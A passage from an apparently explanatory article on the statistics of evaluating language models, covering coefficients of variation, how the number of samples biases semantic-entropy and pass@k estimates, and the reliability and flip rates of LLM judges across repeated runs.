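| Kimi K2.6 | 0.52 | 0.189 | 0.37 | 6.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.35 | 0.152 | 0.44 | 7.2% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 0.38 | 0.175 | 0.46 | 7.7% |

A reader who took the 0.46 for Hunyuan as the CV of its benchmark score would think the benchmark far noisier than it probably is. The opposite mistake is just as easy: a CV of 2% for the run score says little about how much a single task varies. (The means in AutoLab's stability table are higher than those in its main results, 0.77 against 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6, so all these ratios are approximate.)

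AutoLab's ratio also mixes stability with ability. MiMo and MiniMax have the same average spread, but MiniMax has a much higher CV because it scores lower. Xu and colleagues list MiniMax among the weak models that also show high variance, but its spread is smaller than that of Kimi, which has a lower CV. Scores have less room to vary when they are low or near the maximum of 1. Dividing by the mean can be defended as an adjustment for low scores, but it does not adjust for scores near the maximum.

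### What to report where the CV fails

For a rating scale, the simplest alternative to the coefficient of variation is to report the standard deviation, s, in the scale's own units, together with the lowest and highest possible grades. To compare scales of different lengths, an evaluator can divide s by the range instead of the mean. The result is the same whether the scale starts at 0 or 1 and whether it measures clarity or unclarity. In the football studies, using Belz's corrected standard deviations, the spread is 9.7% of the range for clarity, 11.5% for fluency and 5.1% for the guessing task. The guessing task still varies least, as Belz and colleagues concluded. If only the range from 50% to 100% is counted, however, its figure doubles to 10.2%, and clarity varies least.

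A rate should be reported with the number of events, the number of attempts and a confidence interval. The relative standard error, an estimate's standard error divided by the estimate, has the same weakness as the CV. According to *Relative standard error (RSE)*, a definition from the US public health agency CDC, a newer standard has replaced it for judging proportions in national health surveys. NCHS, the agency's statistics centre, bases that standard on a minimum sample size and on the absolute and relative widths of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval.

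This interval uses the probabilities of the possible counts directly, so it remains usable when events are rare. It runs from about 0.5% to 1.8% for 10 failures in 1,000 independent attempts, and from 0 to 0.37% for no failures. The more familiar Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when there are no failures. The CDC notes that 95% Wald intervals contain the true proportion less than 95% of the time.

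If the purpose is to compare models, s needs to be small relative to the gap between their scores. Belz and colleagues collected repeated evaluations of two versions of a text simplifier, using BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, and SARI, which credits words correctly added, kept or deleted. All four CV* values were below 4.2%, but the two versions differed by only 1.8 points on BLEU, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.5, and by 0.2 on SARI, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. One evaluation of each version could easily have put them in the wrong order.

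Systems can also keep the same ranking across experiments when the coefficient of variation is high. Belz's 2025 paper includes three experiments on the fluency of three systems that write scientific definitions. The CV* values were between 20% and 31%, and the systems ranked in the same order in all three experiments. For another study in the paper, the average CV* was 44.8% for the overall quality of news headlines and 10.5% for their social and political acceptability. Belz warns against relying on the combined figure of 27.7%, because it hides the difference between the two.

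With only a few runs, it is also easy to report every score. One variant of the essay classifier, based on word and character embeddings (numerical representations of text), had a CV* of 17.0% over eight results. Belz and colleagues describe its features as particularly hard to reproduce. Seven of the eight scores lie between 0.658 and 0.693. The eighth, 0.391, comes from a team that rewrote the program in another language, and without it CV* would be about 2.5%.

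## What does the number of samples inside the metric change?

For many metrics, drawing more samples per item only reduces how much the score varies between runs. For others, it also changes the average score, so a metric can have a different long-run average with 5 samples per item than with 20. Repeated runs can't reveal this shift because they all use the same number of samples per item and so have the same bias.

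### When the item score is a plain average

Suppose an item's score is the average of K independent samples, each with standard deviation τ. The expected score is the same for every K, but the standard deviation of the average is τ/√K, so halving it takes four times as many samples. If a run's score is the average over N equally noisy items, its standard deviation is τ/√(NK). Five runs with K = 10 contain the same information as one run with K = 50.

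Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, used averages of this kind to grade 2,645 images of boards from university physics and mathematics lectures. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), rated each image from 1 to 10 for readability, organisation and visual elements. To choose K, the researchers had it score one high-quality image 5,000 times, then drew random subsets of increasing size from those scores. The spread of the subset averages fell roughly as 1/√K, and the curve looked flat from about 50 scorings onwards, so they had every image scored 50 times.

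But a 1/√K curve has no point at which it levels off. Plotted from 1 to 100 samples, it seems to flatten somewhere near 20. Plotted from 10 to 1,000, it has exactly the same shape once the axes are rescaled, and it seems to flatten near 200. The number of samples has to come from the precision needed: for a target standard deviation d, K = (τ/d)². The counts from the 5,000 scorings give these values:

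| | Readability | Organisation | Visual elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorings of 9 / 8 / 7 | 4,324 / 676 / 0 | 664 / 4,325 / 11 | 66 / 3,041 / 1,893 |
| Standard deviation of one scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation of an average of 50 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| K for a standard deviation of 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| K for a standard deviation of 0.05 | 47 | 48 | 104 |

Fifty samples are therefore more than enough for some purposes and too few for others. The study mainly compares courses, which have about 47 images each. If the other images vary like this one, scoring each one once would give a course's average readability a sampling standard deviation of about 0.05. But they may well vary more. In an earlier test with a simpler prompt, the standard deviation was 0.48 for an image that averaged 7.3 and 0.75 for one that averaged 4.2. The second image would need about 2.5 times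 as many samples as the first for the same precision.

Scores with little sampling noise can still agree poorly with human ratings. On 98 images that four people also rated, Claude's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the average human rating for visual elements but only 0.12 for organisation, even though the organisation scores were less noisy. The human raters' agreement with one another on organisation was about 0.40. Using 50 scorings had already removed nearly all the sampling noise, so a larger K would not have improved the agreement with people.

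### When K moves the expected score

The 1/√K law applies to averages. If the evaluator had instead taken the most common of the K grades for visual elements, the result would still average 7.63 with one sample, but with several hundred it would almost always be 8. The expected score would then depend on K, even with the same judge and image.

A widely used metric with this property is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. High values serve as a warning that the model may be making things up. The evaluator samples K answers, groups those that mean the same, and puts the share $\hat p_j$ of each group into the formula for entropy:

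$$\hat H = -\sum_j \hat p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if all the answers share one meaning. If the model gives four meanings with equal probability, the true value is ln 4 = 1.386, but the estimate from 5 samples averages only 1.014.

The estimate is too low because a small sample makes the shares look more uneven than they are, and unevenness lowers entropy. A meaning may even be missing entirely, since five samples include all four meanings only 23% of the time. When all four do appear, one meaning must account for two of the five answers, which gives an estimate of 1.332, so no set of five answers gives the true value.

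| Samples (K) | Average estimate | Shortfall | (m − 1)/(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.014 | 0.372 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 1.215 | 0.171 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 1.307 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| 50 | 1.356 | 0.031 | 0.030 |

With 100 questions of this kind and K = 5, the metric would do very well on a stability check even though its average score would be 27% too low. The run score would average 1.01 with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.024, for a CV of 2.4%. Averaging five such runs would not reduce the error. Pooling the 25 answers to each question and computing the entropy once would raise the average to 1.32 without requiring any more answers.

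### Correcting the entropy estimate

The last column of the table shows the leading term of the shortfall, where m is the number of possible meanings. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) and *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) both give this term, and the oldest correction, by Miller, adds it back. In the example, this raises the five-sample average to 1.31. But an evaluator rarely knows m, and using the number of observed meanings instead gives an average of only 1.22.

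The Chao–Shen correction, which comes from ecology, estimates how much probability belongs to meanings that have not appeared. If f of the K answers are the only ones with their meaning, the estimate of the unseen probability is f/K. The method scales the observed shares down to $q_j = (1 - f/K)\,\hat p_j$, then divides each term by the chance that such a meaning would appear at least once:

$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_j \frac{q_j \ln q_j}{1-(1-q_j)^K}$$

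For the four equal meanings and K = 5, the corrected estimate averages 1.49, which is 0.10 too high instead of 0.37 too low. However, the correction raises the standard deviation for a single question from 0.24 to 0.51, so the typical (root-mean-square) error for one question rises from 0.44 to 0.52. Over 100 questions, the extra noise mostly averages out and the corrected estimate is clearly more accurate. The right estimator therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants a score for each question or only for the whole run.

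In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) found a similar trade-off when they drew 10 samples from each of 72 known distributions. When there were more categories than samples, the estimators with the least bias tended to have the highest variance. Their method, which estimates the probability of unseen categories differently, had the lowest average error in those cases. No estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution.

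The same underestimation occurs with real models. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025, each with at most 12 billion parameters, and compared estimates from 10 answers with a reference based on 100. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, the usual estimate had a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. A coverage correction that also uses the similarity between answers reduced this to between 0.69 and 0.83. This corrected estimate had the lowest error for all 20 pairs of model and dataset. The 100-answer reference is probably a little low too, because it uses the same kind of estimate with more samples. Grouping mistakes can also make the entropy too high, if the software treats two wordings of one answer as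 different meanings.

Counting distinct meanings has a similar problem. In *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the plain count from 5 answers differed from the 100-answer count by 4.18 meanings on average, and the count from 50 answers differed by 1.54. The paper's estimator, SHADE, lowered these errors to 2.86 and 1.14.

SHADE, the better count, did not always detect wrong answers better. The test measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one. With 5 samples SHADE did better than the uncorrected entropy (0.694 against 0.671), but with 10 samples it did worse (0.694 against 0.705). This can happen because detection depends only on how the questions rank. An error that lowers every estimate but keeps the order does no harm, while extra noise hurts detection because it can change the order.

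The evaluator can also vary K by question. The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) keeps sampling until the uncertainty in its entropy estimate falls below a chosen level, so harder questions get more samples. It detected hallucinations as well as the standard method with 59% as many samples. It also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, which commercial services do not always provide.

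### Other measures of agreement

Small samples make entropy look too low and agreement look too high. *S-GRADES* measures agreement as the share of samples that match the most common answer. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, this share averages 0.75 with three samples and 0.69 with five, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of samples grows.

The total agreement rate depends on the number of samples, K, because it requires all K answers to be identical. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a rate of 0.82 with two samples and 0.35 with ten. Both figures are correct, but rates computed with different K are not comparable. The share of matching pairs among the K answers avoids this problem because its expected value is 0.82 for any K of 2 or more.

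Counting pairs is a case of a general method, which works for any rule that gives k answers a bounded score regardless of their order. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* that averaging this score over every subset of k stored answers gives an unbiased estimate of its expected value on k new ones. They apply this to majority voting, where the model's final answer is the most common of k attempts. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), expected accuracy on hard questions can be lower with 64 votes than with one, because voting reinforces a wrong answer if it is the most likely one.

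To estimate how often voting succeeds, evaluators need to store the answers themselves, not only whether each was right. In an example from Gui and colleagues, 8 of 20 stored answers are correct and each vote uses 9 of the 20. Voting succeeds 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

### Estimating pass@k

Benchmarks for programming often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here k belongs to the definition, and K is the number of attempts the evaluator actually makes. If c of them succeed, it is tempting to put the success rate c/K into the formula for independent attempts:

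$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{K}\right)^k$$

With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed counting subsets instead:

$$1-\binom{K-c}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

Ten attempts contain 252 different sets of five, and 56 of those contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

The subset formula's 0.778 is preferable even though a problem with a true success rate of exactly 0.2 has a pass@5 of 0.672. The evaluator does not know the true rate, and the same problem will sometimes give one success in ten attempts and sometimes three. Over all possible outcomes of ten attempts, the subset formula averages 0.672, while the naive formula averages only 0.594. The naive average is too low because the pass@k curve flattens as the success rate rises, so an unlucky set of attempts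 lowers the result by more than a lucky one raises it.

With 25 attempts, the naive average for this problem is 0.640, so the model appears to have improved when only the number of attempts has increased. Chen and colleagues warn of this and note that the gap does not fully close even when K is more than five times k.

The naive formula errs in the opposite direction, giving too high a value, when the metric is the chance that all k attempts succeed, a measure of dependability. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, it gives 0.8⁵ = 0.328, but only 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts consist entirely of successes, which gives 0.222.

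The subset formula needs at least k attempts per problem, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. With exactly k attempts, the estimate is unbiased but noisy, because each problem scores either 0 or 1. For the problem above, going from 5 attempts to 10 cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.47 to 0.29. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) treats 2k to 4k attempts as stable enough. However, the number should depend on the precision needed and on how many problems the benchmark has.

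An evaluator who cannot run k attempts per problem has to assume something about how success rates vary between problems. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a flexible family of curves to that variation. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per task, estimating two metrics at k = 60 from 5 attempts. The naive estimates were off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and the fitted ones by 1.4 to 6.6. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the subset formula whenever K, the number of attempts available per problem, is at least k.

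### Looking for drift

An evaluator can test for these effects by collecting one large pool of samples for each item, say 20, and computing the metric at K = 5, 10 and 20. Averaging over many subsets of each size makes the means precise. However, subsets of one pool share samples, so comparing them understates the spread. For a plain average, the standard deviation across subsets that each contain half the pool is 29% lower than it would be across independent sets of the same size. Splitting the pool into non-overlapping blocks avoids this.

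If the metric is a plain average over K samples, its mean should stay the same as K grows, while its spread should fall as 1/√K. If the mean changes by more than the standard error of that change, computed from the differences within items, the formula is sensitive to K or the samples are not independent.

The amount the mean rises each time K doubles shows whether K is large enough to correct the drift. In the entropy example, the mean rises by 0.201 from 5 samples to 10 and by 0.092 from 10 to 20. When each doubling roughly halves the rise, the remaining error is about proportional to 1/K, and doubling the last value and subtracting the previous one removes most of that error. This gives 2 × 1.307 − 1.215 = 1.399, close to the true 1.386. But if every sampled answer has a different meaning, the estimate is ln K and rises by 0.69 at every doubling. Extrapolating from those values isn't safe,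 and the evaluator can only say that the entropy is probably higher than the estimate.

For pass@k, the evaluator should hold k fixed and vary only K, since the true value itself rises with k.

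## Does a steady average mean that individual items are scored reliably?

Suppose a metric scores 1,000 items on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.7. The items' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the run noise in one item's score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The run's mean score then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√1,000 = 0.0063, for a CV of only about 0.9%. But the item scores within a run have a variance of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, of which 20% (0.01) comes from lasting differences between the items and 80% from noise.

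If the evaluator sends the 100 lowest-scoring items to a person for review, only about 17 of them would also be among the lowest 100 in a second run (assuming normal distributions), compared with 10 if the items were picked at random.

Adding items does not make individual scores more reliable. With 100,000 items the CV falls to 0.09%, but the share stays at 20%, because noise cancels only in the average. Noise in individual scores is harmless if the evaluator only compares averages, but it matters when someone uses the scores one at a time, for example as labels for training another model or to check whether an update broke a particular task. It also lowers any correlation with human labels computed over the items.

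### Measures of reliability

The 0.2 is the reliability coefficient of a single item score. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, borrowed the concept from educational testing. With $\sigma_\mu$ for the true spread and $\sigma_e$ for the noise in one item's score,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Evaluators have to estimate the reliability coefficient from repeated runs. The simplest estimate is the test–retest correlation, the Pearson correlation between the item scores of two runs. The runs share the long-run scores but not the noise, so their covariance is $\sigma_\mu^2$, while each run has variance $\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2$. The correlation therefore equals the reliability coefficient, provided the long-run scores stay the same between the runs and the noise is equally large in both. In the invented example of the three summaries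 it is 0.84, although three items are far too few for a useful estimate.

Pearson correlation ignores any shift that affects all the items equally, which is why *Metric Match* (2026) lists it as a measure of correlation and not of agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can count such a shift as error. Its simplest form, ICC(1,1), is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{MS_b+(R-1)\,MS_w}$$

Here $MS_w$ is the average of the items' variances across runs, and $MS_b$ is R times the variance of the items' mean scores. In the invented example, $MS_b$ is 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 and $MS_w$ is 0.458, so the ICC is 0.82. If a judge has no random noise but grades every item one point lower in its second run, the test–retest correlation is still 1, but this ICC is only 0.60 when the items' grades have a standard deviation of 1.

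Other forms of the ICC use a model with a separate effect for each rater, or here each run. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses an absolute-agreement form, which counts differences between raters as error. ICC(2,1) also counts them as error, whereas ICC(3,1) removes them. The form therefore needs to be stated alongside the ICC value.

Krippendorff's alpha also works for categories and ranks, and it tolerates missing scores. It compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement expected by chance:

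$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two scores of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two scores drawn at random from the whole set. For categories, the distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they differ. For numerical grades it is the squared difference, and for ranks it grows with the number of scores that lie between the two. For pass/fail verdicts, alpha nearly equals the reliability coefficient of the verdicts coded as 0 and 1.

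Exact agreement is the share of items that get the same score in every run. The flip rate measures how often a verdict changes. Both are easy to understand, but neither allows for chance. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), an automatic evaluator passes or fails exam questions written by a model. Its verdict changed between repeats for 6.2% of the multiple-choice questions. If half of the questions fail, that flip rate gives an alpha of about 0.88. But the failure rate in production was only 2–4%, and at 3%, two runs that failed questions purely at random would disagree on just 5.8% of them. A flip rate of 6.2% would then mean that the verdicts carry no repeatable information about single questions. (The repeated questions may have failed more often than those in production, so this does not settle how reliable that evaluator is.)

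| Measure | Data it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest correlation | Numerical scores from two runs | Ignores a shift of all items |
| ICC | Numerical scores from two or more runs | Depends on how much the items differ |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or grades, with or without gaps | Also depends on how much the items differ |
| Exact agreement | Categories or coarse grades | Includes agreement by chance |
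| Flip rate | Verdicts such as pass/fail or win/tie/loss | Ignores chance, and has two definitions |

Papers define test–retest reliability differently. Xiao and colleagues define it as a Pearson correlation, while Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define it as agreement between runs, expressed as an alpha.

### Changing verdicts under a steady average

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 (2025) compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard, three times at temperature 0. The run scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, which gives a CV of 1.1%. Between any two runs, however, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. From the first run to the second, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in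 the average. Yorke deliberately chose two models of nearly equal strength, and a more uneven pair would probably produce fewer changes.

The mean was even steadier in *ListQA* (2026), which had GPT-OSS-120B (2025) score 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times. Each model's mean score was between 0.25 and 0.35 and varied by at most 0.0017 across runs. Most individual answers were also stable, but 10–14% did not get the same score in all five runs. We can't convert the rate of exact agreement into a reliability coefficient, because it is also high when many answers score zero.

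Success rates can hide much more instability. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 (2025) answered the same 200 multiple-choice questions about a chemistry simulator four times. Its score had a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, and 59% of the questions were answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. If the answers vary independently, that many unstable questions imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, which is compatible with the observed 4.1 because an estimate from four runs is imprecise.

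Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured the stability of both average and individual scores for three open models used as judges, with three runs at temperature 0.6 on each of three benchmarks. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Accuracy below is balanced accuracy in per cent, the mean of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

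| Judge | Alpha | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.33 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (2025) | 0.63 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 0.79 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

A judge's accuracy can stay steady across runs even when many of its individual verdicts change. One judge's accuracy was 69.8 ± 0.50, but its alpha of 0.63 means that about 19% of its verdicts change from one run to the next, if they are split evenly between the two labels. The test set has 5,212 summaries, so independent changes at this rate would move ordinary accuracy by only about 0.4 points. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 11% of verdicts changing and accuracy moving by 0.3 points, which is also close to the observed figure. Llama's accuracy varied far more than the predicted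 0.6 points, so its changes may not have been independent.

Reliability depends on the task as well as the judge, as the other two benchmarks show. On MT-Bench, the judges compared two conversations and picked a winner or declared a tie. Alpha was only 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons. On SummEval, the judges graded four qualities of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly reliable on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency.

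Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to five runs on SummaC and found no significant change in alpha. This is expected because alpha describes the reliability of a single scoring, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed alpha either.

### Where the noise sits

A flip rate is an average over all items, and usually only a minority of them are unstable. In the study by Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) graded 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons ten times, and 87.5% of the verdicts never changed. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The overall flip rate was therefore 4.9%.

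Near-ties account for much of this. Yorke measured how strongly the judge preferred one answer in one run, then counted how often the outcome changed between two other runs. It changed for 43.4% of the prompts where the judge had shown no preference, but for only about 5% of those where it had shown a strong one. When Yorke had the judge return a verdict without any reasoning, only 2–7% of outcomes changed between runs. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% under the standard criteria, and without human labels there is no way to know whether these steadier verdicts were better.

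In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) compare two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. About three tasks in ten never flipped, while one reached 56% (the rate can exceed 50% because there are three possible outcomes). The answer pairs were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately, so this is closer to a stress test than to an ordinary benchmark. The order of the two answers was also random in each trial, so any bias towards the first answer would add to the flip rate.

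Yagubyan's 13.6% isn't directly comparable with Ayyagari's 4.9%, because Yagubyan measures the share of trials that differ from a task's most common verdict, while Ayyagari measures the share of run pairs that disagree. If 8 of 10 runs favour one answer and 2 favour the other, Yagubyan's measure gives 20% and Ayyagari's gives 36%, since 16 of the 45 pairs disagree. Applying Ayyagari's measure to Yagubyan's results task by task raises 13.6% to roughly 18%.

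The effect on an average is much smaller than one might expect from either number. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark contains about 14 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse close rankings. But a verdict that differs from the majority is not necessarily incorrect, and differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If the changes are independent, a pairwise disagreement of 18% gives the win rate over 100 such questions a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is much less than 14 but could still reverse a close ranking.

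### What voting and averaging can fix

An evaluator who needs reliable verdicts on single items can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's study, a single trial matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 3 votes to match that verdict with 90% probability and 11 votes to match it with 95%.

If every task had the same flip rate of 13.6%, three votes would give about 95%. The study needed 11 because flip rates vary so much between tasks. Voting quickly settles the easy tasks, where one vote was usually enough, but improves the rest slowly. The 15 tasks with flip rates of at least 10% needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes did not bring them to 95%. A task on which the judge splits 60 to 40 needs about 65 votes for 95%. For such a task, the evaluator might do better to record the split, since a near-tie is useful information.

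For numerical scores, averaging K scorings of each item does the same job. Putting the smaller noise variance, $\sigma_e^2/K$, into the reliability formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one scoring and $r_K$ that of the average:

$$r_K = \frac{K\,r}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, provide a good case for checking it. They tested language models on GTOC 12, a 2023 competition in planning asteroid-mining missions. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each plan against 26 true-or-false criteria, and to test its consistency they had it score 20 plans by GPT-5 five times each. ICC(2,1) was 0.748 for one scoring, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87, and 0.937 for the mean of five. The formula gives

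$$\frac{5\times0.748}{1+4\times0.748}=\frac{3.740}{3.992}=0.937$$

It also converts the ends of the interval correctly, to 0.88 and 0.97. Both ICCs come from the same variance estimates, so the match confirms the arithmetic but does not separately test whether the noise averages out. Testing that would take a second set of five scorings, to see how closely its averages follow those of the first.

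In the main comparison, del Campo and colleagues scored each plan only once, arguing that this was enough because each model had many plans (100 in most cases). This is reasonable for comparing the models' averages, but someone who wanted to pick out the best individual plans would have more reason to score each one five times.

The formula can also be solved for the number of scorings needed to reach a target reliability $r^*$:

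$$K=\frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

The metric at the start of this section, with a reliability of 0.2, needs 16 scorings per item to reach 0.8 and 36 to reach 0.9. These values describe how reliably the averaged scores reflect the judge's own long-run score, which may be wrong.

Repetition can still improve agreement with people. In the SummaC table, the majority vote of three runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points for every judge, and for DeepSeek and Qwen it beat even the best single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance. It clearly does compared with the majority vote, but compared with an ordinary single run the loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation for any judge.

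Turning off sampling makes a judge's verdicts repeatable but doesn't make the judge more certain. If it would choose one verdict 55% of the time and the other 45%, turning off sampling usually hides the near-tie. A judge that reasons before answering may not even give its more frequent verdict, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, estimates that across 11 judges, between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scorings came from using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0. A reliability coefficient therefore describes a judge at the settings used to measure it.

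### Same noise, different reliability

The ICC depends as much on the items as on the judge. Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points. On a set of texts whose true grades have a standard deviation of 1, the ICC is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. On a more uniform set with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same judge has an ICC of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26. An evaluator could raise the ICC on the first set further by adding a few very bad texts.

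In Yagubyan's study, the ICC(2,1) of the numerical scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and noise made up 44.7% of the variance across both judges. Yagubyan describes the lower value as poor to moderate reliability. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.60 on a 10-point scale. The coefficients are low largely because the answers were similar in quality, and the standard deviation of their true scores was about 0.67. If that standard deviation were 2 and the noise stayed the same, the reliability would be about 0.92.

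A narrow spread may also help explain why the judges in *Rating Roulette* were so unreliable on fluency. Xiao and colleagues' statistical model of the human ratings in SummEval implies that experts gave about 80–85% of the summaries the top grade for fluency, so a judge had few differences to detect. The narrow spread can't be the whole explanation, because the experts gave top grades for factual consistency just as often, and two of the three judges reproduced their own scores well on that.

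*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by contrast, reports reliable scores for individual items. Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) graded answers ranging from misaligned to aligned three times each at temperature 0. ICC(3,1) was 0.977, and 94% of the answers got the same score in all three runs. The wide range of answers probably raised the ICC, but it does not explain the exact agreement, so the judge was consistent on that task.

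In the extreme case, a judge gives every text a 4. Its average never moves and its exact agreement is 100%, but there is no variance to divide, so the reliability coefficient is undefined. Reporting the noise in scale units next to the ICC avoids most of these misunderstandings. If a paper gives only the reliability and the standard deviation of the observed scores, $\sigma_X$, the noise is

$$\sigma_e=\sigma_X\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$$

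The items in these formulas can also be whole systems, as in one of the first reliability tests of a metric based on a language model. Xiao and colleagues scored the summaries in SummEval twice with each of 16 types of metric, averaged the scores for each of the 17 systems that wrote them, and correlated the two sets of averages. Most metrics were very stable. G-Eval, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the judge, was less stable, and some of its versions fell below the conventional threshold of 0.9. It was more stable with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Each average covered 100 articles, which makes independent noise a tenth as large as in a single score. The test therefore measured whether G-Eval can tell systems apart and leaves open whether its score for one summary can be trusted.

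Reliable item scores do not guarantee a stable ranking of systems. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts as a judge, yet the set of models in its top five changed in 36% to 56% of run pairs, depending on how exact ties were broken. The models in fifth and sixth place were almost level, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 3.6% of its verdicts. Its top five changed in 53% of run pairs, but its top three stayed the same in all ten runs.

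## What does it show when the correlation with human labels barely moves?

In the invented example, the Spearman correlation was 0.50 in both runs. Both runs used the same three summaries and three human grades, so only the metric's noise was redrawn. A correlation that barely moves means this noise is small relative to the differences between these summaries. It is little evidence of what the correlation would be for other texts or raters.

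Word count, an extreme case, gives a text the same score every time, so its correlation with human labels is the same in every run, whether that correlation is 0.7 or zero.

### How far the noise moves the correlation

We can use the metric's reliability to calculate how much a Pearson correlation r should change between runs. Suppose the run noise is independent between items and normally distributed with the same variance for each. Scale the item scores to have variance 1 within a run, and let u be the share of that variance due to noise (1 minus the reliability). Scale the human labels $y_i$ to mean 0 and variance 1. Then r is the average product of scores and labels, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

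New noise changes both parts. With $\mu_i$ measured from its mean, the average product shifts by A and the variance of the scores by B:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i e_i \qquad B=\frac{2}{N}\sum_i \mu_i e_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_i^2-u)$$

For small changes, r shifts by A − rB/2. The variance of A is u/N, the variance of B is (4u(1 − u) + 2u²)/N, and their covariance is 2ur/N. Together they give

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)\approx\frac{u}{N}\left(1-r^2-\frac{r^2u}{2}\right)$$

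With 200 items, a correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9 (u = 0.1), the standard deviation of r between runs is 0.018. Five runs would typically produce correlations within about 0.04 of each other. If the metric were unrelated to the human labels, the standard deviation would be 0.022, so its correlation would look almost as stable as a good metric's.

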